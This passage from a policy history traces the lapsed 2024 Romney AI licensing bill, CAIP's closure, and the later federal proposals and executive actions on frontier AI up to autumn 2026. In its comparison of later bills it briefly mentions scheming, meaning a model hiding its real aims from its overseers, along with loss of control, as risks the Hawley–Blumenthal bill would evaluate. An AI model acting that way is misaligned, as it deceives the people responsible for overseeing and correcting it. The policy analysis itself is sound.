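### Criticism of CAIP's 2024 version

CAIP's more ambitious approach drew opposition that the Romney bill largely avoided. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 version "abjectly unconstitutional". Neil Chilson attacked it in *Reason* magazine, under the headline *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called Chilson's article "deeply misleading". According to Green-Lowe, Chilson had said that the bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather forecasting models, force all open-source projects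 to track their users, and create emergency powers lasting six months.

Green-Lowe's answers are only partly convincing. He said the bill exempted weather models, but Mowshowitz read it as offering them a fast-track application form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Green-Lowe also answered that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. This does not address the charge about tracking users, and the bill's criteria for deployment permits did include a plan for traceability. Mowshowitz, who supported much of the bill, concluded that a high-risk model with public weights would fail five of the eight criteria.

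Green-Lowe said that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval. With that approval they could last much longer, since Mowshowitz found that the President could declare an emergency for up to a year before needing Congress. Mowshowitz worried most about officials' discretion. The bill let them score applicants partly on reputation, and he feared that they would favour insiders or punish companies they disliked.

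### The training threshold

In its comments on the framework, MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so the threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model from December 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations in December 2026. To keep covering models of the same capability, the government would have had to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level.

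MIRI asked the senators to let the regulator update the threshold "nimbly". The bill instead left any change to Congress, acting on recommendations from the Secretary of Commerce. If the bill had become law when Romney introduced it, the first recommendation might not have arrived until December 2026, and the original threshold would have stayed in force until Congress passed another law.

CAIP did not raise this objection in its endorsement, but its 2024 version would have handled the problem better. It required officials to review the thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. It also counted any model with capabilities at or near the frontier as high-concern, so a developer could not have avoided the permits by training such a model with less computing.

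The 2025 version is harder to judge because it exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. If that meant a company's total spending, the 2025 version would probably have covered the leading developers and all their general-purpose models. If it meant spending on a single model, the 2025 version could have covered fewer models than the Romney bill. For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, then 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, far below the $1 billion limit. The 2025 version also exempted narrow AI with limited applications, whereas the Romney bill covered specialised biology models above its threshold.

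## What happened to the bill and to the idea of federal review

### Fifteen days in committee

Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate read it twice that day, which is a formality, and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no later action. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, as all unpassed bills do at the end of a Congress.

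To become law in those fifteen days, the bill would have needed committee approval, majorities in both chambers and the President's signature, all during the Christmas period. The Senate could have skipped the committee stage only if every senator agreed, and the House would still have had to act. CAIP saw this at once and treated the bill as a plan for 2025. The sponsors had stopped taking comments on their framework in May, so they could perhaps have introduced a bill earlier. By December, Romney was about to retire, and this was his last chance to put the text on record.

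CAIP later wrote that Romney's retirement had "somewhat overshadowed" the bill. His retirement also removed the bill's lead sponsor, one of its two Republicans, just as Republicans were taking control of the Senate and its committees. Moran, the other Republican, was well placed to take over because he sat on the committee that had received the bill. John Curtis, who had won Romney's seat, also sat on that committee, according to the member list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Reed, King and Hassan were also still in the Senate.

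None of the four remaining sponsors appears to have reintroduced the bill. A senator can easily resubmit an old text under a new number, but a Republican would have had to go against the new administration to do so. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, even though it had required much less of developers than the Romney bill.

### CAIP's closure

CAIP did not last much longer than the bill. In his May 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe reported about $150,000 in reserves, enough to cover little more than a month of CAIP's minimum budget of $1.6 million a year. He warned that CAIP would lay off its whole team at the end of May unless donors stepped in.

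He blamed a sudden loss of reputation among people who fund AI safety work. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025, CAIP unsuccessfully asked eight funders, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, for money. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. A former staff member later put part of the blame on CAIP itself, saying that it had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs, and that two members of its founding team had left early amid disagreements about its direction.

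The appeal failed, and around the end of May Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". He listed the Romney bill among the bills CAIP had endorsed that Congress had not passed. In their last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost government and business. Kraus left open the possibility that new donations would revive CAIP, but they did not.

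The closure undercut CAIP's strategy, which depended on the organization still operating when Congress wanted to act. Green-Lowe did not expect to pass a strong law in any particular year. He thought Congress would probably act only after a mass movement or a frightening disaster, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. He believed that advocates had already wasted one such chance in spring 2023, when warnings from leading AI figures alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to promote one.

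By May 2025, CAIP had a complete draft law and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It had submitted fifteen proposals for adding AI safety measures to the annual defence and spending bills, and was still following them up. Anyone can still use the draft law, but CAIP's relationships with congressional offices were harder to preserve because they depended on the staff who had held the meetings. One employee compiled internal documents for any successor.

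### The alarm over Mythos

Congress's interest revived about eleven months after CAIP closed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate that followed. Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI began to discuss a mandatory licensing system like the one for new medicines.

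This was roughly the kind of event Green-Lowe had been waiting for, though it was a warning about a model's abilities and not yet a disaster. But the President acted first, without a new law. His executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to certain models. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency would lead tests of how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The order stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

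Ten days later, the Department of Commerce used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

OpenAI was the next developer affected by the new policy. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and adds that the administration reportedly completed a framework for the voluntary scheme in early August but declined to publish it.

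The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes President Trump, but Bullock, who is more sympathetic to some of the administration's concerns, also calls the result de facto licensing. The term fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic received an order while OpenAI agreed to a request. The think tank argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its rival two weeks earlier. That inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible, but OpenAI's statement described the limited release as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government.

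### How the later proposals compare with the bill

Members of Congress worked on their own proposals before and after the Mythos announcement. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. By September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

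| | Who tests | Which risks | Can the government block a release? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | The developer, with a possible review by the Office | CBRN and cyber | Yes, after a review | No override |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Weapons, critical infrastructure, loss of control, scheming, superintelligence | Only if the developer withholds information | No known override |
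| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Private auditors with a federal licence | Catastrophic risks | No clear power | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
| Executive order and export controls (June 2026) | The government, if the developer agrees | Mainly cyber | Not under the order, but export controls had this effect on Anthropic | No known override |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | Undecided | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Yes, but the developer could go to court | Override |

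All the later measures would rely less than the Romney bill on developers testing their own models, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do so least. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that before deploying a model, developers would have to give the Department of Energy its training data, weights and design details. The department could then examine the model directly, which the Romney bill did not expressly allow the Office to do.

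The Great American AI Act draft is closer to CAIP's 2025 model legislation, because both rely on private auditors under federal supervision. The draft's auditors would regularly assess how well a company manages catastrophic risks, so they would not necessarily examine each model before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, would license the auditors.

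Bullock thinks this supervision is essential. Illinois already has a law requiring audits, but the companies pay the auditors, and the state cannot write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors there to compete by being lenient with their customers. Under the draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence. It would also receive $100 million a year, compared with the Romney bill's $50 million for an unspecified period.

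The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to covering the range of risks that Green-Lowe found missing from the Romney bill. The Department of Energy would look for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. It would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. Within 360 days, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, a new agency or, as MIRI notes, nationalisation. Like the Romney bill, however, the bill does not cover models that a company uses only internally. MIRI wanted developers to disclose information before training and before internal use as well.

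The Romney bill gave the government a clearer power to stop a dangerous model than either of these proposals would. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would keep a model off the market until its developer had disclosed the required information, but as MIRI describes it, the evaluation would inform advice to Congress, not decide whether a particular model could be released. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI could penalise a company for not hiring an auditor or for refusing to hand over records. Bullock could not find a clear penalty for a company that took no action after auditors told it that its safeguards were inadequate.

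Bullock complains that in the Fable 5 episode the government seemed to be caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for AI, and that Anthropic had no due process. The Romney bill would have given Anthropic an explanation and two ways to contest the decision. The bill covered cyber risks, so the Office could have reviewed Fable 5 before its release if the model's training had passed the bill's threshold.

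The bill would have been much less useful once a model had been released. The administration acted because of a vulnerability in a model that was already public, and the Office could not have reopened a case after clearing a model. The administration might therefore have turned to export controls even if the bill had become law.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with more checks than the Romney bill contained. It proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn a restriction. It is worried about favouritism and argues that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The Senate negotiators also considered letting companies challenge a decision in federal court, a right the Romney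 bill did not expressly include.

Whether federal law should override state AI laws became a central issue only after the Romney bill lapsed. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override, and Trahan agreed after the Mythos announcement. In return, she got the federal audits and reporting rules.

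Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state law too broadly. He would accept a law that replaced only the three states' safety laws with stronger federal ones. Some commentators already read the draft that narrowly. Bullock doubts a court would, and judges would have little to guide them because no earlier federal law uses the same wording. The Romney bill avoided this dispute by leaving state laws in place.

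These similarities do not show that the Romney bill or CAIP influenced the later proposals. Bullock traces some of the Great American AI Act draft's wording to a different source, California's law, which parts of the draft's transparency section copy almost word for word. CAIP had some contact with Obernolte's office, which published CAIP's endorsement of his earlier AI Advancement and Reliability Act. But he released the 2026 draft a year after CAIP had closed, and the endorsement is not evidence that CAIP helped shape the draft.

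### Where Congress had got to by autumn 2026

None of these proposals had become law by August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, lists only one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when Bullock assessed it, and he expected opposition from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained on the day the draft was released that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Over the summer, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress called early attempts to deal with the problem.

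The Senate talks came closest to reviving the main idea of the Romney bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to let the government block certain unsafe models and to impose a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would probably have gone to the same committee as Romney's, this time with the support of its chairman and the majority leader.

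The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. President Trump was another obstacle. He still opposed regulation despite what his administration had done in June, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

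By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might fail to introduce a bill before the November election. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which included a federal role in testing AI models.
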